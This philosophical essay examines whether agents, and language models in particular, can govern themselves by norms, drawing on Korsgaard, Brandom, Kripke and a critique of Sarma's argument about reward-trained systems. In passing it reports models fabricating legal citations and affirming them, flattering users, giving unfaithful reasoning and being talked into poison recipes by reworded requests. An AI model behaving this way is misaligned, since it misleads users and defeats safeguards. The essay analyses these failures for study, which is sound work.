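A child who learned honesty from a parent and now admits to lies that nobody has noticed is enforcing the norm on their own conduct. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks that governing oneself in this way is what makes someone an agent. Her view is structural, but it grounds norms in how a person reasons about what to do rather than in metabolism or history.

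In *The Normative Constitution of Agency*, Korsgaard (2014) contrasts two conceptions of agency. On the naturalistic conception, someone is an agent when their own mental states cause their movements. On the normative conception, which she defends, people make themselves agents by following certain principles.

### From acting to having principles

Korsgaard makes the case at length in *Self-Constitution* (2009). The central argument runs roughly as follows:

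1. People cannot avoid acting, since even a decision to do nothing is a choice.
2. A movement is somebody's action only if that person is its author.
3. A person is the author of a movement only if it comes from the person as a whole, and not just from some force inside them.
4. Only someone who chooses by a principle is a whole in this sense.
5. So everyone who acts is committed to choosing by principles.

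The second and third premises explain why a sneeze is not an action even though it comes from the sneezer's own body. In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, Korsgaard (2008) defends a picture she finds in Plato and Kant, in which reason and passion have different jobs within a person, like the offices of a state. She rejects David Hume's picture, in which they fight for control of the person. When Canada's foreign minister demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology, Canada has demanded it, because the country's constitution gives the minister that role. A Canadian commentator who makes the same demand is only expressing a personal opinion. Similarly, the whole person acts when they consider a desire and decide to act on it, whereas a desire that bypasses their judgement is only a force at work in them.

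The fourth premise is the hardest step in the argument. Suppose you want both to meet your friends and to finish work you promised for tomorrow. If the stronger desire simply wins, you have only watched it happen. If you decide by the principle that promised work comes first, you can regard the choice as yours, as long as you regard the principle as an expression of yourself and not as one more force acting on you. Korsgaard concludes that someone who never chose by any principle would be "a mere heap" of impulses.

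Choosing by a principle means being prepared to make the same choice in relevantly similar circumstances. Korsgaard identifies this with Kant's categorical imperative, the requirement to act only on policies that one could will as universal laws. It requires only that one act on what one takes to be reasons, and it allows for revision when an unforeseen exception comes up. In *Constitutivism and the virtues*, Korsgaard (2019) sums up agency as being "autonomously efficacious". Autonomy gives rise to the categorical imperative, and efficacy to the hypothetical imperative, which requires people to take the means to their ends.

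*Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical notice of the book, questions whether only a principle can play this role. Harry Frankfurt described a mother who concludes that she has most reason to give up her child for adoption, but finds when the time comes that she cannot do it. She hasn't changed her mind about the reasons, but she wants to keep this child and wants that desire to determine what she does. She adopts no view about what other mothers should do or what she should do another time. Her decision seems as much her own as any could be.

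Korsgaard might answer that the mother could step back from her second desire and see it as just another force inside her. But the mother could step back from a principle in the same way. Korsgaard says elsewhere that this regress stops at principles constitutive of rational activity. That may be right, but the argument was supposed to establish that there are such principles. In practice, as the notice points out, most people stop reflecting when they have to act.

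So the argument does not show that every agent needs principles, but it does describe one good way for a norm to become a person's own. The person considers the norm, endorses it and lets it settle conflicts between their desires. Neither a bacterium nor a chess program does this. A language model can at least write out such a process, weighing a user's wish for information against the risk of harm, but what it writes might not influence its answer.

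### How anyone could act badly

A theory that defines action by the principles it must follow may seem to rule out bad action. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, treats this as a general problem for attempts to ground morality in the requirements of agency. If an action has to conform to the categorical imperative, then anything that violates the imperative isn't an action, so nobody can act wrongly. The imperative also wouldn't be a norm, since no action could fail to meet it.

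Korsgaard replies by comparing actions to houses. A house is supposed to provide shelter, so a house with a leaking roof is a bad house, but it is still a house. It becomes a heap of bricks only when it fails completely. Actions can likewise be defective without ceasing to be actions.

For this to work, unity has to come in degrees. The critical notice objects that having a principle of choice doesn't come in degrees, since a person either chooses by one or does not. It also objects that Korsgaard moves without argument from having an inner constitution to having a good one. Korsgaard's example is Jeremy, a student who sits down to study, goes for a walk to clear his head, is drawn into a bookshop, meets a friend who takes him to a bar, and goes home with a headache before his beer arrives. He gets nothing done, but he has followed one principle all evening, which is to do whatever he most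 wants at the moment, so if having a principle is enough for unity, he is as unified as anyone.

Korsgaard also wants to derive the moral law, which requires people to act only on principles that all rational beings could follow together in a workable system of cooperation. This is a much bigger step. If two people want the same object, each could accept that the other has an equally good reason to shoot first, and their principle would be universal but not moral. Korsgaard tries to solve this problem by arguing that people must treat one another's reasons as having force for them too. Normative agency does not depend on whether this argument succeeds, since even a ruthless person who despises carelessness fails by their own standard when they are careless.

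### Why be an agent?

Even if nobody can be an agent without following certain principles, Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, asks why anyone should care. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", a being that is very like an agent but lacks the aim supposedly constitutive of agency. When philosophers tell it that it is not really acting, it replies, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent". The rules of chess bind only people who have a reason to play chess, and the rules themselves can't supply that reason. If agency is like chess, its principles bind only those who have a reason to be agents, and that reason must come from something other than the principles.

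Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, every other activity, including playing chess and deciding to give it up, is also an exercise of agency. Second, a chess player can ask whether chess is worth playing without making a move in the game, but anyone who asks whether agency is worthwhile is already weighing reasons, which is what agents do. A shmagent who argues with philosophers is therefore taking part in the activity it claims not to care about. People can deliberately suspend their agency for a while, for example by taking a sleeping pill, but the standards of agency still apply to them while they decide whether to take it.

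This reply shows that nobody can escape agency by arguing, but not that agency's standards deserve to be followed. A prisoner who cannot leave can still ask whether the prison's rules are fair. Ferrero grants that agents who reflect on agency may not be able to justify it.

Others think the objection asks for too much. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents real reasons to act even if there is no further reason to be an agent. Similarly, a borrower has to repay a loan even if they had no good reason to borrow. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also calls the objection overrated, but argues that philosophers on both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norm comes from.

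Enoch challenges the claim that some norms bind every agent unconditionally. A system could have norms of its own, in the modest sense, even if that claim is false. The dispute raises a different problem for machines, because a language model can print the shmagent's speech word for word, and Ferrero's reply applies only if printing it amounts to genuinely giving and asking for reasons.

### The case against optimised systems

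Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that no system produced purely by optimisation can govern itself, however capable it becomes. Sarma is mainly concerned with language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second network, the reward model, learns from people's rankings of answers to give each answer a single score.

Sarma distinguishes norms from rules more sharply than usual. A rule such as "do not output this phrase" can go on a list, whereas a norm such as "do not assert what you lack the evidence for" covers situations that nobody has foreseen. The argument is that such norms cannot govern these systems:

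1. Norms can govern a system only if it treats some boundaries as fixed, and not as one value to weigh against others.
2. They can govern it only if it also has an alarm, outside its reasoning, that stops the reasoning when a boundary is under threat.
3. Training on a reward puts all values on one scale and produces a system that always chooses whatever scores highest.
4. On a single scale every boundary has a price, and a system that always maximises has nothing that could stop it.
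5. So norms cannot govern a system that training on a reward has produced.

Sarma calls the first condition "incommensurability" and the second "apophatic responsiveness", and holds that any system that meets both is an agent, whatever it is made of. A system that meets neither is an instrument, and there is no middle ground between the two. An instrument is like a recording of a witness's testimony, which can be accurate but not honest.

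The all-or-nothing verdict conflicts with Chai and Railton's graded view. They count regulating oneself by norms as only one of the abilities of more sophisticated agents, alongside memory for past events and joint planning. On their view, a system without this ability could still be an agent. But Sarma's conclusion would still matter if it applied only to this ability.

Sarma also says that demanding proof of the difference between norms and rules is self-defeating, because the demand appeals to a norm about evidence. But someone can accept that norm and still ask whether having norms requires these two mechanisms. The argument seems to have no published reply yet, and several of its steps are open to question.

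### Whether everything on one scale is for sale

Sarma illustrates the fourth step with numbers. If accuracy adds 100 points to a system's reward, the system will give up accuracy when doing so adds 101 points of user satisfaction.

Suppose a system scores its answers on one scale, where accuracy adds 100 points and user satisfaction adds at most 50. An accurate answer that the user hates scores 100, and a false answer that delights the user scores 50, so the system always chooses accuracy. Satisfaction could outweigh accuracy only if it could add more than 100 points. In general, the system will never cross a boundary if doing so loses more points than everything else combined could add.

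The limit has to apply to the total. If one lie could earn 50 points in each of three later conversations, it would earn 150, and the boundary would give way. Risk is a further difficulty. Suppose an answer that gains 50 points of satisfaction has a probability *p* of being false. Its expected score is

100(1 − p) + 50

which is more than 100 whenever *p* is below 0.5. So the system would never tell a certain falsehood to please somebody, but it would accept a 40% chance of one. Raising the value of accuracy to 10,000 brings the acceptable risk down to 0.5%, though never to zero. People with firm principles face the same difficulty. A doctor who would never knowingly harm a patient still prescribes drugs that occasionally do, and someone who refused to run even the smallest risk of saying something false could hardly speak.

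Sarma rejects an infinite penalty for crossing a boundary because it is mathematically unstable and would leave the system maximising. A finite penalty with a limit on the rest of the reward avoids the instability. Sarma could still call the result a strongly weighted preference, because the system would cross the boundary if satisfaction were worth more. But changing the reward in that way would make it a different system. A person of firm principle might also give way after brain surgery, and we wouldn't conclude that they had always been willing to trade the principle away.

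Sarma makes a similar claim about *lexicographic* goals, which a system ranks in strict order. Suppose a system ranks accuracy above user satisfaction and can choose between a dull accurate answer, a pleasing accurate answer and a delightful false one. It discards the false answer, however delightful, and picks the more pleasing of the other two. Sarma objects that the system must at some point stop improving accuracy and turn to satisfaction, and that accuracy becomes tradeable at that point. But a strict ranking has no such point, because satisfaction only breaks ties. Some practical versions do have one. For example, a system might require accuracy of at least 95% and then pursue satisfaction, so it might let accuracy fall from 99% to 95% to please the user. It still would not let accuracy fall below 95%, so the threshold itself is not tradeable.

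A single score can often express a strict order of priority too. If accuracy and satisfaction are both whole numbers from 0 to 9, multiplying accuracy by ten and adding satisfaction ensures that one extra point of accuracy outweighs any change in satisfaction. No single number can represent the order if accuracy varies continuously and the slightest loss of it must outweigh any gain in satisfaction. But computers can represent only finitely many values, so training on a single score doesn't in principle rule out firm boundaries, though a network might not learn them reliably.

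Sarma's first condition may also be too strict. Someone who weighs every consideration against every other, as some utilitarians try to, would count as an instrument, even if they scrutinised their own conduct and corrected their mistakes. Korsgaard's account is more flexible, since a just person will break a promise if the survival of the world depends on it, even though the promise is still binding.

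### An alarm outside the reasoning

Sarma defends the second condition with a regress argument. Any finite system's reasoning will sometimes fail, for instance when it is overloaded, so something must check it. If the checker also works by reasoning, it may fail too and need its own checker, and so on. Sarma concludes that the checker must be an alarm that interrupts directly, without inferring anything. Pain is one model, since somebody who touches a hot stove pulls their hand away before thinking about it. Another is the watchdog timer in some computers, which restarts the machine if its software stops responding.

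But alarms that don't reason can also fail. Some people are born unable to feel pain, and a watchdog timer can break. If fallibility starts the regress, it starts for these alarms too. If an alarm only has to be fairly reliable, a checker that reasons may be good enough. Accountants catch mistakes by adding up a column again in a different order, even though the same person reasons through both calculations. The regress supports the conclusion that a checker should not fail at the same time and for the same reason as the thing it checks.

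The alarm also has to detect what it is responding to. Detecting heat is easy, but detecting whether a lawyer has enough evidence for a claim seems to require inference. Sarma wants norms to apply to unforeseen situations, which takes judgement, but also wants an alarm that works without judgement. An experienced lawyer may feel at once that something is wrong with a citation, but this feeling depends on years of learning, and a trained network might acquire something similar.

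Sarma contrasts a pilot who stops trusting contradictory instrument readings in a storm with an autopilot that carries on optimising. But real autopilots can also stop relying on such readings. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected itself when ice blocked the airspeed sensors and their readings disagreed, without first calculating that disconnecting would score higher.

Suppose a domestic heater's thermostat has a thermal fuse, which melts and cuts the power if the heater gets dangerously hot. Nothing can outweigh this limit, however cold the room is, and the fuse interrupts the thermostat directly. The heater therefore seems to meet both of Sarma's conditions, but it doesn't plausibly have norms of its own. Sarma could reasonably reply that the boundary has to be normative and not just a temperature, but then the two conditions no longer explain what makes a boundary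 normative.

### Shaped by reward or seeking it

The third step is that training produces a system that always picks whatever scores highest. An ordinary language model instead picks words according to the probabilities it gives them. The reward model helped shape its weights in training but is normally not involved when it runs.

Even a model that always picks the most probable next word can miss the most probable sequence, contrary to Sarma's claim that a model will always output the highest-scoring one. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "no" a probability of 0.4. After "yes", two continuations are equally likely, so each full answer has a probability of 0.3. After "no", one continuation has a probability of 0.9, so that full answer has a probability of 0.36. The model picks "yes" and misses the most probable answer, and the scores being compared are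 probabilities rather than rewards.

Some systems maximise a score when they run. A developer can have a model write sixteen answers and use the reward model to choose the best, and a chess program searches for the position it rates highest. A network might also learn to work out what its trainers would reward and aim for that. Whether a particular network does so depends on what it learned, which a description of its training does not establish. The CoinRun network, for example, kept running to the right even when its estimate of future reward fell.

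The fact that we can *describe* a model as maximising something also doesn't show what governs it. The theorem of McGregor and colleagues lets us describe any deterministic policy this way, including that of a person who would never lie. Sarma accepts much the same point about theories that redescribe all human behaviour as a kind of optimisation, and says that they cannot settle what governs people.

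Natural selection also favours whatever scores highest on a single measure, reproductive success, so people seem to be a counterexample to the whole argument. Sarma replies that selection gave people dispositions that helped their ancestors, and that people act on these without constantly calculating how to have more descendants. Some of these dispositions, such as the ability to override an impulse, then operate independently of reproductive success. For example, a manager who is chasing higher profits can still stop when the next step would be wrong.

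This defence applies almost unchanged to a trained network. Training on reward built the network, but when it runs, it applies what it learned without using the reward. If selection for a single quantity could produce creatures with firm boundaries, training on a single quantity need not fail to do so. Sarma might reply that the two differ in degree, because evolution shaped people's brains only loosely and left much to later learning, while training adjusts every weight in a network directly, which may leave less room for anything with its own logic. That difference might make firm boundaries less likely in networks, but it would not show that they are impossible, which is what Sarma claims to have shown.

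Sarma's account of people at work creates another difficulty. Sarma says that professionals who have to approve AI outputs at high speed decline into "criteria-checking optimizers" and may eventually lose the capacity to stop at a boundary, though better-run institutions could restore it. If working conditions can remove and restore this capacity, it depends heavily on learning, which makes it harder to be sure that no kind of training could produce it.

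The way a model was built does not rule out its having norms, so we have to examine the model to find out whether it has them. None of this shows that any existing model does.

### Refusals and added modules

Sarma argues that training a model to refuse harmful requests gives it only a heavily weighted habit, not a boundary. On Sarma's account, when a reworded request gets a poison recipe out of a model, the new wording has made compliance score higher than refusal. But a pharmacist who supplies a drug because of a skilfully forged prescription has failed to recognise that the norm against supplying it applies, rather than letting something else outweigh that norm.

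A tester could distinguish between these explanations by leaving the danger obvious and raising the apparent benefit of complying, perhaps by describing a grateful user or an urgent deadline. If the model complies more often as the benefit rises, it is weighing the benefit against the danger. If it complies only when the wording hides the danger, it is failing to recognize the danger.

Sarma argues that adding a filter does not help either, because it manages an instrument from outside. The same objection applies to GRACE, a more elaborate proposal. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* that current systems combine moral constraints and the pursuit of goals in a single policy, so nobody can inspect or challenge the constraints separately. They propose a system with three parts. A moral module determines which types of action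 are permissible, a decision-making module (which could be a language model) picks the most useful action of a permissible type, and a guard blocks any action outside those types.

The moral module uses a logic in which one reason can override another. In one example, an AI therapist starts with a reason to protect private information. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The system keeps the patient's location private and does nothing. A "moral advisor", which may be a person or a committee, responds that it should have reported the danger, and the module adds a reason to report that takes priority over privacy. If the patient also asks the system not to intervene, the reason to report conflicts with a reason to respect the patient's wishes. Neither has priority, so the decision-making module may choose either course. If it decides to phone for help,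 the guard can check that the number belongs to an emergency service.

Here privacy gives way to safety without the two being weighed against each other. A norm can therefore yield to a more important one without being open to trade-offs. Sarma leaves out this possibility by treating every norm as either an absolute boundary or a weighted preference. GRACE's weak point is that when the order of priority doesn't settle a question, as with the patient's request, the part of the system that pursues goals makes the decision.

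Sarma says that GRACE confirms the argument, because separating the moral module from the optimising part would be unnecessary if the optimising part could govern itself. At most, this shows that the optimising part cannot govern itself. Planning and self-restraint may also depend on different parts of the human brain, yet we attribute norms to the person. Whether the moral module is inside or outside the system depends on where we draw the boundary. In an appendix, Sarma allows that a mixed system might have the right kind of interrupt and calls this an empirical question about the system's design. This position is hard to reconcile with the verdict on GRACE.

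A better reason to doubt that GRACE would have norms of its own is that its reasons come from the moral advisor, who always has the final say. Those reasons do govern the system, since a change to the moral module changes what the guard permits, but they are set from outside, like the temperature on a thermostat. Jahn and colleagues treat the system *as if* it were a moral agent and leave open whether it is one. They mention two proof-of-concept implementations and are still developing the full version.

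### Whether failures can prove that the capacity is missing

Sarma holds that observation can never show that a system has the capacity to be governed by norms, because even people know of this capacity only from the inside. However, observation can show that a system lacks it, because the lack causes systematic failures such as flattering users or inventing facts.

People also flatter and invent things, and Sarma says that a person who does so still has the capacity but has failed to use it. Failures alone therefore cannot show that a model lacks the capacity, except to someone who already accepts the argument about optimisation. Sarma does not count good behaviour against the argument either, because Sarma expects a capable model to imitate norm-governed behaviour closely. The claim that nobody can verify the capacity from outside is also hard to reconcile with Sarma's stated focus on "verifiable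 control architecture". If the alarm is a mechanism that stops other processes, researchers can look for it by disabling parts of the system and checking whether those processes still stop.

Most of the failures Sarma cites date from 2022 and 2023. In *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023), lawyers submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When they asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real, it said they were. Research from the same period found that models agreed with users' false statements, gave reasons that did not reflect how they had reached their answers, and produced harmful material when requests were cleverly worded. These problems persist, but many models can now search for a case before citing it and check a draft before sending it. The ChatGPT of early 2023 is therefore poor evidence of how often current models fail, and even weaker evidence that such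 failures are unavoidable.

Sarma makes one prediction that could be tested on current models, which is that a model trained to stop inventing legal citations will "inevitably" invent medical records or financial data instead. Sarma's reason is that training only removes particular failures and never supplies the general norm. If developers penalised invented citations in law alone, and the model also became more willing to admit ignorance about medicine, it would have learned something more general than a list of forbidden outputs. This would not prove that the model holds honesty as its own standard, but it would be evidence against the claim that training can only remove particular failures.

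Sarma recommends that people treat a model's answers as hypotheses, check the ones that matter and protect the human expertise that checking requires. This advice is sensible whether or not the argument works, because an unreliable agent needs checking as much as an unreliable instrument does. Sarma also concludes that an AI system can bear no responsibility and that people must bear all of it, and this conclusion does depend on the argument.

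## Norms that come from being held to account by others

Someone who governs themselves by a rule needs a way to tell whether they have kept to it. Many readers of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) take him to doubt that anyone could tell this entirely alone. They conclude that norms belong to a shared practice whose members correct one another, and that only its participants have norms.

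### How a community could settle what the rule is

The answers a person has given so far fit more than one rule, as do the outputs of Kripke's adding machine. A second rule that explained how to apply the first wouldn't help, because the person could misread that one too. If we can make any answer fit the rule, we can also make any answer conflict with it, and then no answer is right or wrong.

In Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein solves the problem by no longer looking for a fact about the individual. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, on this view we may say that somebody means five by "five" if, in enough cases, they use the word as the rest of us do. In Kripke's example, a customer hands a grocer a slip that reads "five red apples", and the grocer counts aloud to five, handing over an apple at each number. If the grocer often stopped at three,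 customers would complain and eventually doubt that the grocer meant five by "five".

Members of the community can still make mistakes. Someone who adds 68 and 57 and gets 115 has probably forgotten to carry a 1, and we would still say they were adding. We would be much less sure that someone who answered 5 was adding.

Kripke contrasts this with a Robinson Crusoe who has lived alone since birth. If Crusoe confidently calls a blue stone "green", nobody can correct him. Whatever seems right to him counts as right, so he can't actually be right or wrong.

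Simon Blackburn replies that communities are no better off, since whatever seems right to the whole community would then be right. A community's answers also fit more than one rule, just as an individual's do. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker add that a practice requires many occasions but not necessarily many people. If Crusoe cuts a notch every morning and later realises that he cut two on the same day, he seems to have caught his own mistake. A defender of Kripke can object that Crusoe has only his own judgement to go on, but the same is true of a community. Other people provide a useful extra check, but this does not show that norms require them.

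### Keeping score

In *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, Robert Brandom treats conversation as a kind of scorekeeping, in which each speaker keeps track of what the others have committed themselves to and what they are entitled to claim. The content of a claim depends on what counts as evidence for it, what else it commits the speaker to and which other claims it rules out.

Suppose Ana and Ben find some orange mushrooms, and Ana says that they are chanterelles. Ben now also takes her to be committed to the mushrooms being edible, although she hasn't said so. He has no reason to doubt her, so he treats her as entitled to her claim and might repeat it to a friend on her authority. Then he turns one over and sees thin, blade-like gills, whereas chanterelles have blunt ridges. He tells Ana, who must either defend her claim or give it up. She looks for herself and withdraws it.

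| Move | What Ben takes Ana to be committed to | Does he treat her as entitled to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana identifies the mushrooms | They are chanterelles and edible | Yes, by default |
| Ben points out the gills | They are chanterelles and edible | Not unless she can answer him |
| Ana withdraws her claim | Neither | There is nothing left to defend |

Ben can no longer repeat the claim on her authority either. If Ana had agreed about the gills but kept calling the mushrooms chanterelles, he would have counted her as holding two incompatible commitments. If she often makes such mistakes, he will stop taking her word about mushrooms. Brandom suggests in one remark that challenges like Ben's might be the fundamental part of this practice, and the philosopher Jeremy Wanderer follows up that suggestion.

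Ben's attitude to Ana differs from that of someone taking the intentional stance. If an observer predicts that Ana will cook the mushrooms and she throws them away, the observer has made a mistake, but if Ben relies on her claim and falls ill, the mistake is Ana's. Ben's reactions also change what she does, since his challenge makes her look again and the prospect of losing his trust gives her a reason to be careful. Ana keeps score too, so she can object that his challenge was unfair. An opponent can predict a chess program's moves without either of them holding the other to account.

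### Norms that depend on suitable responses

Response-dependent norms are a middle case between norms that exist whatever anyone thinks and norms that exist because somebody attributes them. A property is *response-dependent* if having it consists in being disposed to produce a certain response in suitable people under suitable conditions. For example, on a response-dependent account of colour, a tomato is red because it would look red to people with normal eyesight in daylight. It is still red in a dark cupboard, and someone who thinks it is brown because of a street lamp is wrong.

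Vaesen (2006), in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, develops an account of this kind for artefacts. The account combines Dennett's stances with Philip Pettit's idea that we can explain what a system does by saying what it ought to do *if* it is to count as a certain kind of thing. For example, if a machine is to count as an adder, it ought to give 11 for 7 and 4.

Vaesen argues that this "ought" is more than a prediction. If you have left your car's headlights on all night, you may say that the car ought to start while fully expecting that it won't. The "ought" also isn't always a criticism of the makers, since an old car that no longer starts is malfunctioning even if its designers did everything they should have done.

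Vaesen claims that such norms are objective to a limited extent, because once we treat a machine as an adder, not just any answer will do. That is true, but the norm depends on the condition we start from. If the machine is to count as a capped adder, it ought to stop at 9,999, and if a boulder is to count as a paperweight, it ought to be much smaller. We need some further fact, such as what the makers wanted, to choose that condition. For people, the condition is that they count as rational, which is already a norm. Vaesen's account therefore makes sense of the standards we apply to artefacts, which we don't ask to explain their failures, without making those standards the artefacts' own.

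### Whether everyone can be wrong

A whole community can be mistaken, so agreement doesn't settle what is correct. If everyone in Ana's village called the mushrooms edible, the villagers who ate them would still fall ill.

In Brandom's account, the majority can be wrong about what follows from a claim. Each scorekeeper distinguishes between what Ana thinks follows from her claim and what the scorekeeper thinks really follows. Anyone can draw the same distinction about the whole village, or about their own past opinions, and nobody's perspective is privileged. Jürgen Habermas doubted that social practices could yield objective norms in this way, and Brandom defends the account against him in *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*.

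The doubt is reasonable, because the account explains how one person can *treat* everyone else as wrong but not what would make that person right. If everyone else thinks a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat, the poison makes the dissenter right. With a convention, such as driving on the right, there may be nothing for the whole community to be wrong about. So how far a community can be mistaken depends on the norm.

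A second difficulty concerns the attitudes that are supposed to create norms, such as Ben's treating Ana's claim as one she has to defend. If treating something as incorrect just means punishing it, we can describe the practice without mentioning norms, but then too many creatures engage in it. Guard bees attack intruders from other hives, and few people would say that the bees hold the intruders to a norm. If treating something as incorrect means judging that somebody has broken a norm, only creatures that already grasp norms can do it.

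In *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, Lauer (2009) discusses these as the charges of reductionism and circularity. Lauer argues that one reading of Brandom's main book, *Making It Explicit*, avoids both, but only if we correct Brandom's own general account of the book's project.

Kripke's solution has a similar problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains. Suppose we accept that no facts determine which rule anyone is following, but keep the useful norm of saying that people mean addition by "plus" only if their answers mostly agree with ours. This norm is itself a rule, so if there are no facts about who complies with rules, there are none about whether we comply with this one.

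The attributional thesis faced the same problem with its regress of interpreters. Defenders of a shared practice can reply that its members need not come one after another. Adults treat a baby's babble as speech before it is speech, and they correct the child until it is. This explains how newcomers join, but the adults already have norms. The first community might have developed gradually from animals that merely punished one another, though that history would not explain what turned their punishments into criticism. John McDowell avoids the problem by taking customs as basic. People trained to follow signposts just follow them, without first interpreting them. But if customs already contain norms, they cannot explain what norms consist of.

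### Whether a language model can take part

A language model could take Ana's place in the conversation. It can identify mushrooms, give its evidence, recognise that gills count against chanterelles and withdraw its claim. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) suggests that models trained only on text may fit an extreme version of Brandom's theory that leaves perception out of reasoning. Models that also process images could fit Brandom's own version. Such a model could use a photograph of the gills as evidence, much as Ben used the mushroom itself.

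Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, denies that this would make the model a participant. People can keep score of its outputs, but it undertakes no commitments, because having a commitment depends on position, not ability. A participant must be open to challenge and sanctions and must bear the consequences of losing an entitlement. Fenoglio concludes that no behaviour can show that a model has such a position. Similarly, driving well does not show that somebody has a driving licence.

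But an authority can grant a licence to someone whose driving hasn't changed. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems a position in the practice. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the norms stay on the human side because of what participation requires, not because of the current state of technology. If the position depends on institutions, the asymmetry between humans and AI systems may be real today but not permanent.

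Some of what a position involves already exists for models. Users challenge their claims, and developers withdraw models that perform badly. But usually no consequence reaches the speaker. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's theory to explain why it matters when the claims in a text are stronger than its evidence supports. Readers use those claims as premises for further conclusions, and nobody holds the speaker to account for the results. If Ana is wrong about the mushrooms, Ben will remember next week, but a model that gives the same bad advice usually starts its next conversation with its reputation intact and no memory of the mistake.

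The same problem affects the model that says it does not want to help people cause harm and then supplies a poison recipe. A user can point out the inconsistency, and the model may apologise and withdraw the recipe, as Ana withdrew her claim. For Fenoglio, the model has still failed only by people's standards. A less demanding critic might count it as a participant if the challenge also changed how it responded when somebody later asked for another recipe.

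In *Agents without Agency*, a paper for the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is a relation between a system and those who deal with it, not a property of the system. They borrow two dimensions of agency, flexibility and accountability, from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman. Flexibility is the capacity to control one's behaviour, design it to achieve something and foresee how others will react. Accountability means that others praise or blame the agent, recognise its right to act and to give its reasons, and hold it to duties.

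They apply this scheme to six definitions of agents from AI research in the 1990s. Five locate agency in the individual and leave out accountability. The exception is Cristiano Castelfranchi's, which includes obligations such as returning a favour.

Timaite and Castelle ask whether users would blame an AI agent for failing, expect it to answer for what it did, or give it a gift and expect one in return. In 2025, they thought at least some of these questions sounded absurd, and that blaming models was pointless partly because they did not keep learning from it. They recommend that regulators license AI systems as accountable for limited purposes, as California has done with self-driving cars, for which it has also revoked permission. They warn that companies may otherwise blame their products for harm that the companies should answer for.

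This warning fits badly with another of their claims, that language models are agents, but only for the researchers who ascribe the relevant qualities to them. If ascription were enough, a company could make its product accountable by describing it as accountable. To reject the company's excuse, we need to distinguish between calling a system answerable and having a working practice of holding it to account. Brandom's account draws this distinction because it requires participants to be able to respond.

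### Looking for norms without assuming a psychology

Norms might also exist among systems that never give reasons. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, adapt a definition from animal research that assumes nothing about what goes on in anyone's mind. They count a regularity in a group's behaviour as a norm if the members maintain it through their reactions to one another and similar groups could have settled on a different one.

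Maintenance in this sense has three requirements. The members must be able to influence one another. Each must have a *stake*, which is anything it acts as if it cares about. And they must be able to affect one another's stakes through reward or punishment. The definition leads to three tests:

1. Does behaviour in the group become more alike?
2. If researchers remove the members' means of affecting one another's stakes, does the regularity disappear? (It still counts if the same community maintained it earlier and the members have since internalised it.)
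3. If researchers run the group many times under similar conditions, does it settle on different behaviours?

Animals that all drink at the only waterhole in a dry landscape pass the first test but fail the second, because the lack of other water keeps them there. Firms that trade shares at high speed pass the first two, since each invests in faster connections only because its rivals do. But they fail the third, because every such market moves toward the highest speed that technology allows. Sharecropping contracts in India pass the third test. In a survey of over 300 villages, almost everyone within a village divided the crop on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

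Pricing algorithms can behave more like the villages than the traders. Calvano and colleagues (2020) had learning algorithms set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish undercutting with temporary price wars. In 1,000 runs with identical settings, they settled on different prices, depending on how they had interacted.

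So the algorithms seem to have a norm by this definition, though a thin one. An algorithm can start a price war, but it cannot object that one was undeserved, as Ana could object to an unfair challenge. Anagnou and Salge do not claim that the members of such groups have motivations, so passing the tests does not show that any algorithm holds the price as its own standard. The third test may also exclude too much. If every society came to forbid killing one's neighbours for no reason, that rule would fail the test, even though it would clearly still be a norm.

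Fenoglio holds that conventions among AI systems become norms only when people take them up and evaluate them. But the algorithms could punish price cuts for years without anybody noticing, and Fenoglio would call this a stable pattern rather than a norm. Part of the disagreement is only about the word "norm", and the rest is about whether mutual punishment is enough to make a price *incorrect*. Brandom faced the same problem with the guard bees.

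### Two experiments with language models

Anagnou and Salge apply their definition to two published experiments. In the first, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models conform to a majority. They chose questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then showed it a list of identical wrong answers, supposedly from other participants. The models often switched to the wrong answer, especially when the majority was large or the model was uncertain.

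The models' behaviour moved towards the group's, but no group was maintaining that behaviour. The other participants were lines of text, which could not react to the models or affect anything the models had a stake in. Anagnou and Salge call the result an *emulated regularity*. Human communities maintained the habit of conforming, and the models learned it from what people wrote.

In the second experiment, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had 24 language-model agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten names. Each gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. The agents remembered their last five rounds and were told to collect as many points as possible.

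Such a group converges because an agent does better on average by picking the name most of its recent partners picked, and each agent that picks it makes it more attractive to the others. Suppose four of an agent's last five partners picked one name and the fifth picked another. If the next partner is likely to choose in the same proportions, the more popular name is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 70 points on average, and the other is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = −20.

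Every population settled on a shared name, and the name varied between runs. Anagnou and Salge therefore count the convention as a norm. It passes the third test only weakly, however, because the groups favoured certain names even when individual agents did not.

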